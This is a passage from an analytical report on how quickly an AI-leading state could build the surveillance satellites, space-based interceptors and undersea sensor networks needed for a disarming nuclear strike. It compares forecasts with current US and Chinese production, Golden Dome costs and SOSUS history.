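Pimpale expects large savings even without better robots, because aerospace companies employ many engineers, lawyers and administrators, and AI can already do part of their work. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28% to 48% of their spending, and sales and administration another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% is the cost of production, which covers materials, parts, technicians and some engineers.

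On these figures, even if AI did all the research, development and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of between two and a little over three, because the companies would still have to pay for production. The tenfold reduction that Pimpale predicts would also require production to become three to five times cheaper.

Pimpale thinks it could because the price of bought-in parts also covers a lot of design and testing. A star tracker, a camera that a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand. Its maker has to recover the cost of development and testing from a small number of sales. Military suppliers also spend heavily on compliance paperwork and on staff with security clearances.

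AI might make equipment like the star tracker cheaper, but part of the tracker's price covers physical tests, and Rocket Lab's and Firefly's research budgets also include propellant, test stands and hardware. Both are young companies developing new rockets. A missile maker that has built the same design for twenty years probably spends a smaller share of its money on development, so automating development would save it less. A tenfold saving is more plausible for new equipment bought in small numbers, such as specialised satellites, than for missiles already in production.

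Pimpale dates the necessary AI to the mid-2030s, using tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete take people. The forecast starts from models that complete one-hour software tasks 80% of the time and expects models to complete tasks of several days in the early 2030s. Progress has been faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Progress is probably several years ahead of the forecast, but the exact gap is hard to state because the new figure may rest on a success rate below 80%.

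AI models are weaker at tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. In one test, METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Weapons engineering includes work that software can check, such as whether a circuit layout meets its specification, and work that takes judgement, such as deciding which fault to worry about in a new seeker.

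If the AI arrives sooner than Pimpale assumed, a buildup could start sooner, but its length would still depend on the factories.

### Why the slowest steps matter most

Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, describes how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a share $p$ of the time becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

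A hypothetical weapon might need 30 months of design and paperwork, then 12 months of testing, then 18 months to build a factory, for a total of 60 months. If AI made the design and paperwork ten times faster, the total would fall to 33 months. Making them instantaneous would save only three more months, so most of the remaining possible gain lies in testing and construction. Also building the factory in eight months, as Tesla did, would cut the 33 months to about 23.

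Pimpale accepts that, however capable the AI became, development would eventually go only as fast as people could run experiments and report the results. Good simulations would reduce the number of tests, and engineers could start building the factory before testing ended, though they would have to redo some of the work if a test went badly.

Economists have reached similar conclusions about whole economies. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a set of tasks in which the slow ones, or "weak links", hold back the rest. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would greatly raise growth, since machines could then copy themselves, but that automating research alone might not. That favours Binder's robot-based route to fast growth over one that relies mainly on cheaper design.

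In reply to the weak-link argument, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Moving workers does more to raise output than to shorten any single step, because twenty people cannot make a month-long endurance test finish in a day.

Besides testing, another difficulty is tacit knowledge, meaning what experienced workers know how to do but have never written down. In the 2000s, American engineers needed years to relearn how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in nuclear warheads, because few records and few experienced staff remained. They eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity, which the original makers had not realized. An AI trained on the old documents would have missed it too. Cameras on the factory floor, as Davidson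 and Hadshar propose, could preserve this kind of knowledge in plants that are still running. They would not help much with a product that nobody had made before.

Materials are a third constraint. Most large solid-fuel rocket motors use ammonium perchlorate, which only one American company produced in quantity in 2025. The fuel also has to cure for days inside the motor. A manufacturer can cure more motors at once, but it first needs more casting pits, safety clearances and enough ammonium perchlorate.

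### What weapons plants and shipyards deliver

Current arms production is a useful check on these projections, because the United States has both the leading AI companies and an urgent need for missiles. According to John's *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (2026), the Navy fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the war with Iran, after buying an average of only 86 a year for a decade. Replacing 1,000 at that rate would take nearly twelve years. The rate reflects how many missiles Congress funded more than how many the factory could make, but years of small orders also gave suppliers little reason to keep spare capacity.

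Poor organisation has been part of the problem. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the armed forces had no overall plan for improving their munitions stocks. This was partly because no office was responsible for making one (Lawrence 2026, *The military lacks an ‘overarching plan’ to improve munition stockpiles*). Pentagon officials largely agreed with the auditors' recommendations.

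In August the Pentagon signed agreements meant to triple production of Patriot interceptors and quadruple production of THAAD, which intercepts missiles at greater heights (Oliverio, *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*, 2026). The agreements, with Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, are worth more than $3 billion (Singsit, *US DoW signs deals for PAC-3, THAAD interceptor production*, 2026). About a week later the Pentagon gave manufacturers 21 days to submit plans for "significantly faster" production (Oliverio, *Pentagon gives industry 21 days to submit plans*, 2026).

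These are plans for future capacity. The most recent full-year delivery figure is 620 advanced Patriot interceptors, in 2025. Even if the plans succeed, the growth would be modest compared with the projections. Tripling output in three years would mean doubling it every 23 months. If tripling took seven years, the length of a missile contract described in Al-Monitor's *Pentagon inks 7-year missile-production deal amid Iran war shortage* (2026), the doubling time would be about four and a half years.

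Outside analysts doubt that the money is enough. *Munitions Procurement and the Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the large increase requested for 2027 necessary but insufficient. Experts quoted in *US doesn't have enough interceptors for war with China* (Tucker, 2026) said much the same about the wider effort to rebuild stocks. *Army re-evaluating munitions procurement goals as Iran war continues* (Myers, 2026) reports that by October the Army was reconsidering how many munitions it needed, with Patriot missiles a top priority. Manufacturers have reason to hesitate before building new plants if they do not know how large the final order will be.

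The Pentagon's Replicator programme also fell short of its target. Launched in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap uncrewed vehicles within two years, it had fielded hundreds by the deadline. A later programme, Drone Dominance, set a target of hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. Ukraine's output suggests that this is physically possible, since these drones use commercial parts. Replicator's shortfall was therefore due more to how the Pentagon chooses and buys equipment than to the limits of manufacturing.

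New companies hope to do better with large modern factories. Anduril, an American weapons company founded in 2017, announced a five-million-square-foot plant in Ohio in January 2025 and said it would eventually make tens of thousands of uncrewed systems a year. Plans like this deserve caution until the products appear. Denain and Rivière describe a humanoid robot factory in the United States, run by Agility Robotics, that has a stated target of 10,000 robots a year but makes between 150 and 500.

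In *April 2026 Letter*, the aerospace analyst Richard Aboulafia doubts that newer companies' preference for making most parts themselves can solve the problems of expanding weapons production. He thinks this method works well in low-volume industries such as space launch. Production volume matters here because a disarming strike would need thousands of interceptors as well as launch vehicles and satellites.

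Shipbuilding is slower still. The US Navy wants two Virginia-class attack submarines a year, but the two yards that build them have built only about 1.2 a year since 2022. They lack experienced welders and pipefitters, and parts from suppliers arrive late. Robots could eventually help, but much of the work is in cramped compartments that differ from one another, which are harder for robots than an assembly line. Small uncrewed vessels avoid some of these difficulties because they need no living quarters or reactor, and ordinary factories can make many of their parts.

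As of 2026, very capable AI and strong demand had not yet produced rapid growth in the output of complex American weapons. This doesn't show what a fully automated plant could do, because no government has one making missiles. A state relying on AI for a quick buildup would first have to change its factories and purchasing rules.

China starts from a stronger industrial position than the United States, with more of the toolmakers, component suppliers and trained workers that an expansion would need. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total and over eight times the American number. Its shipyards build more than half of the world's merchant tonnage, while American yards build well under 1%. Merchant shipbuilding is only a rough guide to how many warships or undersea vehicles a country could make, though, and public figures for Chinese missile output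 are too poor to estimate how fast it is growing.

A lead in AI might therefore take a long time to become a lead in hardware. Pimpale put the American lead in AI over China at about seven months in early 2026. If two equal economies doubled their output every year, a seven-month head start would give the leader only about 50% more output than its rival. If output doubled every three months, the same head start would give the leader five times its rival's output.

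## Satellite networks and space-based interceptors

Of all the equipment a disarming strike needs, satellites are the closest to something industry already mass-produces. SpaceX had roughly 10,000 Starlink internet satellites in orbit in 2026. A radar network for tracking mobile launchers could be much smaller. A network of orbiting interceptors that could stop a surviving submarine's missiles might have to be at least as large as Starlink, and each satellite would be harder to make than a Starlink satellite.

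### How many satellites it takes to follow a truck

Commercial radar satellites can already detect a moving truck, and Pimpale estimates that one passes over a given area about every 30 minutes. These passes are frequent enough to find a mobile launcher but not to track it. Because orbits are predictable, crews can work out when the next satellite is due and drive between shelters before it arrives. Each time the attacker loses sight of a launcher, it also has to distinguish it again from other heavy trucks on the road.

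Radar satellites fly low because the echo from a target weakens with the fourth power of its distance. The drawback is that a low satellite can see only a small part of the Earth and passes over it in minutes. Suppose each one orbits at 500 kilometres and can use its radar on ground between 265 and 1,045 kilometres to either side of its track. The two strips have a combined width $W$ of 1,560 kilometres, and they sweep over the ground at a speed $v$ of about 7.06 kilometres a second. If $N$ satellites spread their passes evenly over the Earth's surface area $A$, 510 million square kilometres, the average time between passes over any point is

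$$T = \frac{A}{N\,W\,v} \approx \frac{770 \text{ minutes}}{N}$$

The table shows what this means for a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour.

| Satellites | Average time between passes | Distance the truck can drive | Area it could be in (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 |
| 77 | 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 |
| 154 | 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 |
| 770 | 1 minute | 0.7 km | 1.4 |

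Ten times as many satellites cut the search area a hundredfold. A satellite keeps a given spot within reach for about five minutes, so 154 of them would give nearly continuous coverage if each arrived just as the last one left. But real passes bunch together. With random timing, 154 satellites would leave a given road uncovered more than a third of the time, and 770 would leave it uncovered less than 1% of the time. Planners can space the passes better than randomly, so a few hundred satellites is a reasonable guess for nearly continuous coverage.

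The estimate leaves out several difficulties. A radar can illuminate only a small part of the area within its reach at once, so a launcher in that area may go unwatched. Mountains cast radar shadows, so the attacker needs views from more than one side. Tunnels and decoys would raise the number further. Even with perfect tracking, a launcher can move while the missile is in flight. A truck can drive nearly seven kilometres in ten minutes, so the attacker would have to correct the missile's aim on the way or use several warheads.

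If the satellites flew higher, at 1,000 kilometres, the same calculation gives about a third fewer of them, but each would need at least ten times the radar power to see the same truck. In 2023 China launched a radar satellite, Ludi Tance-4, into a much higher orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where it can watch one region for long periods. Its images have a resolution of about 20 metres, roughly the length of a large launcher, so a truck would be little more than a dot.

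### How long recent networks took to build

Several governments and companies have recently built networks of this size or larger, and most took three to four years from a firm start to the first launch.

| Network | Start | First launch of regular satellites | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Development Agency, Tranche 1 | First contracts, February 2022 | September 2025 | 43 months |
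| US reconnaissance network | Contract, 2021 | May 2024 | About 3 years |
| US moving-target satellites | Public disclosure, May 2021 | Planned for 2028 | About 7 years |
| Starlink | Announcement, January 2015 | May 2019 | 52 months |
| Guowang | State company founded, April 2021 | December 2024 | 44 months |

The starting points are not equivalent, since a contract comes later in a project than an announcement.

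The Space Development Agency (SDA) is an American military agency set up in 2019 to buy small satellites quickly, in batches called tranches. Tranche 1 has 126 satellites to relay data and 28 to track missiles, according to Albon's *York delivers 21 satellites for Space Development Agency launch* (2025). The agency planned to start launching them in September 2024 but postponed the first launch several times, as Albon reported in *Space Development Agency delays next launch amid supply chain woes* (2025). It did so mainly because some suppliers were short of money and struggled to expand production, according to Albon's *Production scaling woes delay next Space Development Agency launches* (2024).

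York, which built the first 21 satellites, delivered them about two weeks before launch, so rockets were not the problem. After the launch, the agency expected the satellites to enter service within four to six months (Albon, *Space Development Agency launches first operational satellites*, 2025). But checking them in orbit went slowly at first, and launches paused. Launches resumed in July 2026 (Scully, *SpaceX Rocket Delivers Satellites for Military's New Missile Warning/Tracking System*, 2026). In August, the agency's director said that checks on the July satellites were going much faster (Jewett, *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster*, 2026). By then Congress was considering whether to dissolve the agency into the Space Force (Novelly, *Space Development Agency resumes key satellite launches after delays, watchdog criticisms*, 2026).

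Older methods of buying satellites have not been quicker. The launch of the first of the Space Force's new large missile-warning satellites was also delayed from 2025 to 2026, according to Albon's *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025).

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, did better by starting from a commercial design. Reuters reported in 2024 that SpaceX had signed a $1.8 billion contract in 2021 to build the NRO a network based on Starlink technology. Regular launches began in May 2024, and the NRO had put up around 200 satellites by late 2025. SpaceX, which already had a satellite factory and its own rockets, thus took four to five years to get from the contract to a network of useful size.

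The satellites that matter most for tracking mobile launchers belong to a separate programme, the ground moving target indicator (GMTI). They will replace the E-8 JSTARS, a radar aircraft that could tell tanks from trucks. Pimpale thinks the satellites will almost certainly be able to make the same distinction, and puts the first launches in 2028. Their number and resolution are secret. A related network will track aircraft. In May 2026 the Space Force awarded SpaceX nearly $4.2 billion for the first part of this network, two days after awarding the company nearly $2.3 billion for a military data network, according to Wolfe's *SpaceX Gets Nearly $4.2 Billion Nod From Space Force For Initial SB-AMTI* (2026).

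Starlink shows how fast output can grow once a production line works. SpaceX launched about 900 satellites within 18 months of the first batch. It launched about 2,000 in 2024 and about 3,000 in 2025, which means its factory was building roughly eight a day in 2025. SpaceX could do this because it reuses its rockets, chooses its own launch dates and can tolerate losing a few satellites in a batch.

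China has not yet matched that pace. It is building two large internet networks, Guowang, run by a state company and eventually expected to have about 13,000 satellites, and Qianfan, backed by Shanghai's city government. Qianfan's owner aimed to have 648 satellites in orbit by the end of 2025 but had 108, and Guowang had fewer than 200. Factories have slowed the work, but rockets have probably slowed it more, because no Chinese company had recovered an orbital booster by the end of that year. China is stronger in reconnaissance. In 2025 the US Space Force counted more than 500 Chinese satellites that could gather intelligence, including many with radar, though they do not yet provide continuous coverage.

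### Why one missile takes hundreds of interceptors

A space-based interceptor is a small rocket that leaves its satellite and hits a missile in the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, when the engine is still burning. The missile is then easy to see and has not yet released its warheads or decoys. But the interceptor has little time to reach it, so it must already be close when the missile takes off.

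The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) describes a system designed to fire two interceptors at each of ten missiles launched together, so 20 interceptors must be within reach of the launch site. Satellites in low orbit move constantly relative to the ground, so keeping 20 within reach at all times takes 7,800 in orbit, according to passages quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. That is 780 interceptors in orbit for each missile.

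If the 7,800 were spread evenly, each would have to cover 1/390 of the Earth's surface. The radius of that circle is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{510{,}000{,}000}{390\,\pi}} \approx 645 \text{ km}$$

The number of satellites needed is inversely proportional to the square of this radius, which depends on how long the interceptor can fly before the missile's engine stops. If a faster-burning missile cuts that time by a third, the attacker needs about 2.25 times as many interceptors.

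Other estimates of how many interceptors are needed per missile vary widely. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and deterrence, says that reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors, and that faster missiles would take many times more. An analyst quoted by Responsible Statecraft puts the ratio as high as 1,000 to one, and Pimpale uses 10,000 to one. The ratio depends on the missile and on the interceptor's speed, how quickly it can launch and which latitudes it has to cover.

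All these ratios are for missiles launched at once. Pimpale says a submarine fires about one missile a minute, and a satellite crosses a circle with a radius of 645 kilometres in about three minutes. New interceptors would keep arriving while the submarine was still firing, so stopping its salvo should take fewer satellites than stopping 20 simultaneous launches. Several submarines firing together from the same waters would largely cancel this advantage.

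The thin air at 300 to 500 kilometres also drags satellites down within about five years, so CBO's network would need nearly 1,600 replacements a year and about 30,000 satellites over two decades. This limits the size of a network, since a factory making 3,000 interceptors a year could never keep more than 15,000 in orbit.

### Golden Dome

No state has ever deployed interceptors of this kind. The United States is trying to build them as part of Golden Dome, a national missile-defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The Air Force proposed them as early as 1961 in a programme called BAMBI, and President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative made them well known in the 1980s, according to FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026).

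Trump said in May 2025 that the whole system would cost $175 billion and be complete in three years (SpacePolicyOnline, *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026). The Pentagon now aims for a first working capability by summer 2028 and completion in 2035 (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). The first stage will mostly connect existing equipment. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that it would give priority to defending against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by "rogue" states. That aim is much narrower than the original order, which also covered Russia and China (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026).

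The interceptors are at an early stage. Twelve companies passed a first round of ground tests by August 2026, including tests of satellite propulsion and of passing data from sensors to interceptors. Flight tests begin in 2027, when each team that gets an interceptor to a chosen point in space will earn $126 million. Large production contracts would come only after further rounds. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the programme's first large tests were of command software and the links between sensors and weapons. These are probably the parts that AI can speed up most.

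China may be slightly ahead in testing space-based interceptors, though one test is far from a network. Reuters reported that in October 2026 a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, fired an interceptor at a missile launched from Earth. Nobody outside China seems to know whether it hit. No American orbital test has been made public, according to Trevithick's *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (2026).

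Cost estimates differ more than the schedules do. Guetlein estimates $185 billion over ten years. CBO estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years, including $743 billion for the interceptors. Without them, its total falls to $448 billion, as Defense One (2026) reported. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has given a range of $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Responsible Statecraft puts Harrison's figure at $3.6 trillion.

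Guetlein told Congress that outside analysts multiply the price of an old system, and that the programme doesn't work that way (NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026)). Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies stressed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) how much CBO had to assume about the number and type of interceptors. The Pentagon is partly to blame for that, since it refused CBO's requests for briefings. Harrison's simpler explanation for the gap is that the Pentagon isn't building what the president's order described. That fits what Guetlein told Congress in April, that the interceptors would not go into production unless they were affordable.

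Money is already a constraint. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but the Pentagon asked for most of the next year's funds through a special budget bill that the Senate majority leader thought unlikely to pass. In August Guetlein warned that the effort would probably end without that money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. Senate appropriators proposed $9.4 billion in November to fill part of the gap.

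Even CBO's full design could not stop a large Russian or Chinese attack. That matters less for a disarming strike, because the interceptors would only have to stop the missiles that survive it. Still, stopping ten missiles would cover only half the load of one American missile submarine.

### How Pimpale's numbers compare

Pimpale thinks a state with a large enough AI lead could set up a surveillance system for finding submarines in two to four years, with the satellites taking longest, and could build the missile defences in three to five. The interceptor network would have 100,000 satellites and cost about $20 billion. Half of that would go on launching the one-tonne satellites at $100 a kilogram, and half on the satellites themselves at $100,000 each.

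Pimpale's unit price is very low. He starts from a 1988 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, a Reagan-era design for small orbiting interceptors, of about $0.9 million to $1.5 million each in today's money. He then reduces it roughly tenfold to account for mass production and AI. But Brilliant Pebbles never reached production, so the starting figure is a forecast. CBO expects an average of $22 million per satellite, with launch at $500 a kilogram making up less than 5% of the total, so cheaper rockets alone would hardly change its result.

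Pimpale's total is easier to defend than its parts, because the low price goes with a very high number of satellites.

| | Pimpale | CBO |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites in orbit to stop ten missiles launched together | 100,000 | 7,800 |
| Cost per satellite, with launch | $0.2 million | $22 million |
| Cost of the first full set | $20 billion | About $170 billion |

If AI made CBO's satellites ten times cheaper, the first set would cost about $17 billion, slightly less than Pimpale's figure, and replacements would cost about $3.5 billion a year. A superpower could afford both, so cost would not rule out a network sized for ten missiles. A tenfold saving is a lot to expect, but it is much less than the hundredfold difference in unit price.

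The three-to-five-year schedule is harder to reconcile with 100,000 satellites. Building them in three years means making 33,000 a year, eleven times as many as SpaceX launched for Starlink in 2025. If output doubled every year from Starlink's level, factories would need about three and a half years just to reach that rate. An interceptor also resembles a Patriot missile more than an internet satellite, and manufacturers made only about 620 of the most advanced Patriots in 2025. Rocket motor problems delayed the Next Generation Interceptor, a new ground-based weapon, by 18 months, according to Novelly's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026).

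Launching 100,000 tonnes would be just as demanding. A reusable Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, lifts about 17 tonnes, and the company flew Falcons about 165 times in 2025. At that rate, the launches would take about 36 years. Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, might carry 100 tonnes, so it would need a thousand flights, or nearly one a day for three years. In May 2026, CBO still described rockets of this class as under development.

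By contrast, Falcon 9 could launch a network of CBO's size, 7,800 satellites, in under three years if each satellite weighed a tonne and the rocket carried nothing else. Factories would have to make 2,600 satellites a year, a little below Starlink's rate. Pimpale's schedule is therefore plausible for a network that can stop about ten missiles at once, but only after engineers have a tested interceptor that factories can copy. The time needed to develop that interceptor must be added to the schedule, and Golden Dome will have taken more than two years to reach its first flight tests.

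The surveillance estimate is more plausible. A few hundred radar satellites would be a small order for a factory like Starlink's, even allowing for their larger antennas and power supplies. Four years is close to what the NRO needed with SpaceX's help. Every network in the table took more than two years just to reach its first launch, so a state could meet a two-year schedule only by adapting a satellite already in production. Building more satellites would not resolve whether radar could find submarines at all.

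### Which step sets the pace

The slowest step varies by network. For American surveillance satellites, it has been getting a new design into steady production, especially at small suppliers. The Space Development Agency (SDA) had money, contracts and available rockets, but still started a year late. In February 2025, the Government Accountability Office found that the SDA had not fully demonstrated the laser links its satellites use to exchange data. AI could shorten design work and find faults sooner, but a supplier that makes ten laser terminals a month would still need more machines and trained staff to make a hundred.

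Launch capacity is the tighter limit for China, and it would also limit the United States if it wanted tens of thousands of interceptors. Reusable rockets could remove much of that constraint, and both countries are already developing them for commercial reasons.

Processing the data is unlikely to delay either country for long. Software has to find a few hundred launchers in a continuous stream of radar images and pass on their positions within minutes, and AI is improving quickly at this work. Checking the satellites in orbit takes longer, as the SDA found, though the faster checks in July suggest that operators speed up with experience.

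Spectrum rules add some delay for commercial networks. American regulators took 16 months to approve Starlink's application, which SpaceX filed in November 2016, but the company kept developing the satellites in the meantime. Armed forces can use frequencies their governments already control. Procurement rules and budgets slow military programmes much more than spectrum rules do. Golden Dome's interceptors must get through four rounds of competition and several votes in Congress. A government that feared for its survival could skip most of these steps.

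The length of a buildup also depends heavily on what a state already has in orbit when it starts. If the GMTI satellites launch on time and the interceptors pass their flight tests, an American buildup that began in the early 2030s could skip the three or four years that new networks usually need before their first launch. Most of the remaining time would go into making and launching more of the same satellites.

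## Undersea sensors and uncrewed underwater fleets

Nobody has shown that satellites can reliably find a missile submarine that moves slowly at depth, so an attacker would also need sensors in the sea. It could lay them on the seabed, tow them behind ships or mount them on uncrewed underwater vehicles. The number it would need depends mostly on each sensor's detection range, which is often only a few kilometres against a quiet submarine.

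### Covering a patrol area

Lasers penetrate seawater better than radar does, but according to Pimpale, a satellite laser could find a submarine only within about 200 metres of the surface, and clouds block it. Navies therefore still have to listen for submarines, and the sea is full of other noise. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had heard the other.

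A sensor that works well in one season or direction may detect almost nothing in another. Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) reports that background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary a hundredfold between winter and summer. East of Hainan, a small change in direction can change how much sound is lost along its path by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

A Chinese navy study that Stefanick cites estimated how far away American sensors could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, south-west of Okinawa. A line of microphones towed by a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres. A much longer array on the seabed, listening for particular tones, would detect it at 30 to 63 kilometres. If the submarine sped up, the seabed array would detect it at 52 to 90 kilometres, which is one reason missile submarines patrol slowly.

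If each sensor detects everything within a range $r$, covering an area $A$ takes at least

$$N = \frac{A}{\pi r^2}$$

sensors. Stefanick puts the Russian and Chinese patrol areas at about 3 million square kilometres each, and the American one at roughly ten times that.

| Detection range | Sensors for the Russian or Chinese area | Sensors for the American area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km (towed array, pessimistic) | 950,000 | 9.5 million |
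| 6 km (towed array, optimistic) | 27,000 | 270,000 |
| 30 km (seabed array, pessimistic) | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 63 km (seabed array, optimistic) | 240 | 2,400 |

The real numbers would be higher. Detection circles must overlap to leave no gaps, which adds about a fifth. Shallow water shortens detection ranges, and American submarines are probably quieter than the Chinese ones in the study. Even 6 kilometres is a generous range for a small vehicle, which has room for only a short array.

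Vehicles also run out of power. Another Chinese study estimated that a large underwater vehicle with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, which takes 12.5 days. If its post is 1,000 kilometres from base, it spends nine of those days travelling and has three and a half left to listen. Allowing five days for refuelling and repairs, each post needs

$$\frac{12.5 + 5}{3.5} = 5$$

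vehicles. At a range of 6 kilometres, the 27,000 posts in a Russian or Chinese patrol area would therefore take about 135,000 vehicles. Vehicles that glide slowly or rest on the seabed would last much longer. Refuelling stations nearby would help too, but the attacker would have to put them in waters that its rival defends.

### Searching and following

An attacker could manage with fewer vehicles if they kept moving and searched the area just before the strike. Because the submarine moves too, it may slip into water that the searchers have already covered, so the chance of finding it never quite reaches 100%. With $N$ vehicles searching at speed $v$ for a time $t$, the chance is

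$$P = 1 - e^{-2rvNt/A}$$

Stefanick considers a case in which ten American attack submarines search 3 million square kilometres for five missile submarines. The attack submarines move at 10 kilometres an hour, detect everything within 10 kilometres and meet no resistance. Their chance of having found all five boats is about 10% after 60 days and 77% after 180 days. By day 180, their chance of having found any given boat is 95%.

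By the same formula, a 95% chance of finding each boat within a day would take about 1,900 vehicles. At a detection range of 6 kilometres, it would take 3,100, and at 1 kilometre nearly 19,000. A 95% chance of finding all five boats would take about 50% more vehicles.

The submarines' positions would soon be out of date. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a modern submarine within about 3.6 kilometres. If the submarine can move 9 kilometres in an hour, an attacker would need at least six of these weapons to cover everywhere it could be an hour after the last contact. After a day, the attacker would need 3,600. So the attacker must either strike almost at once or have the vehicle that finds a submarine keep following it.

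Following a submarine is difficult because passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance. A follower can work out the distance by manoeuvring, but only if it is faster and more agile than the submarine. Stefanick thinks underwater vehicles are unlikely to do this reliably in the next decade or two.

The vehicles could instead trail a submarine in relays, each handing over to another before its power ran out. Since nobody knows where the submarine will go, a replacement would have to be within signalling range everywhere. Stefanick assumes a signalling range of 10 kilometres and a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres, which would require about 100,000 vehicles at sea at once. Even at that range the submarine could probably hear the signals, but halving the range would quadruple the number of vehicles needed.

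The attacker could avoid the search by following each submarine from the moment it left port, as American crews did with Soviet boats in the Cold War. But the defender knows where followers would have to wait and can concentrate its sensors there.

### How long the American seabed network took

The best precedent for an ocean-wide sensor network is the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), which the US Navy built to detect Soviet submarines. The dates below come mainly from a log in *SOSUS/IUSS* kept by Castillo, Holdzkom and Smock, who worked on the system.

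| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1951 | Six-element test array at Eleuthera in the Bahamas |
| June 1952 | Navy orders six stations, soon raised to nine |
| February 1955 | First station begins work, in Puerto Rico |
| April 1956 | Ninth Atlantic array begins work |
| October 1957 to May 1958 | Five stations open on the American Pacific coast |
| March 1966 | Iceland station opens |
| December 1968 | Midway station begins work in the mid-Pacific |
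| October 1974 | Wales station begins work |

The first array thus took 32 months from the order, and the ninth took 46. When the order came, engineers had already laid a full-size prototype at Eleuthera. DOSITS's *The Cold War*, a history of the system, describes the prototype as 1,000 feet long with 40 hydrophones, or underwater microphones. The Navy had to pay for a larger cable factory and assign ships to lay the cable, according to Merrill, a retired engineer from a Navy undersea laboratory. At one point the network had 30,000 miles of cable and more than 1,000 hydrophones.

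Extending the network from the western Atlantic to Wales took another 18 years. That overstates the minimum time, because the Navy added stations as Soviet submarines changed their routes rather than trying to build them all at once.

Geography made the work much easier. At a certain depth, differences in temperature and pressure trap sound in a layer where it can travel for hundreds of miles. The Navy chose sites where the continental shelf was narrow, so that deep water lay close to land. Friendly territory from Barbados to Nova Scotia let the Navy build an arc of stations facing the open Atlantic. Soviet submarines were noisy, and to reach the open Atlantic from their northern bases they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

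An attacker today would have few of these advantages. Russian and Chinese missile submarines patrol close to home, partly in shallow water where sound does not carry as well. American submarines patrol the open ocean, and China has no comparable chain of friendly coasts from which to run cables. SOSUS had 36 known installations by 1981, but covering one Russian or Chinese patrol area would take about 240 seabed arrays, even at the most optimistic range in the first table.

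A working array was also not yet a reliable detector. When analysts later reviewed about 30 possible Soviet contacts from 1955 to 1962, they judged only one genuine, a diesel submarine that the Cape Hatteras station detected in January 1962. The first detection of a Soviet nuclear submarine followed that July. Few Soviet submarines came near the American coast in the 1950s, which probably explains part of the delay before the first confirmed detection.

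The Soviet Union eventually got around the network by building quieter submarines and longer-range missiles, which its boats could fire from Arctic waters. The US Navy responded with ships towing very long arrays. Developing this system took longer than building the whole fleet. The Navy placed the development contract in the mid-1970s, began the first operational patrol in January 1985, and had 18 ships by March 1990.

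### Underwater fleets now under construction

The US Navy ordered five Orcas, which are large uncrewed underwater vehicles, from Boeing in early 2019 and expected the first by December 2020. Boeing delivered a test vehicle in December 2023. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office found that the programme was at least $242 million over its original estimate, and that the Navy had not made Boeing show it was ready to build the vehicle before work began. An Orca recharges its batteries with a diesel engine, which gives it a long range but makes it easier to hear.

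Australia's Ghost Shark program moved faster. The government and Anduril agreed in 2022 to develop three prototypes in three years, and the company showed the first in April 2024, a year early. In September 2025 Australia ordered dozens of production vehicles for A$1.7 billion over five years, with the first due to enter service in January 2026.

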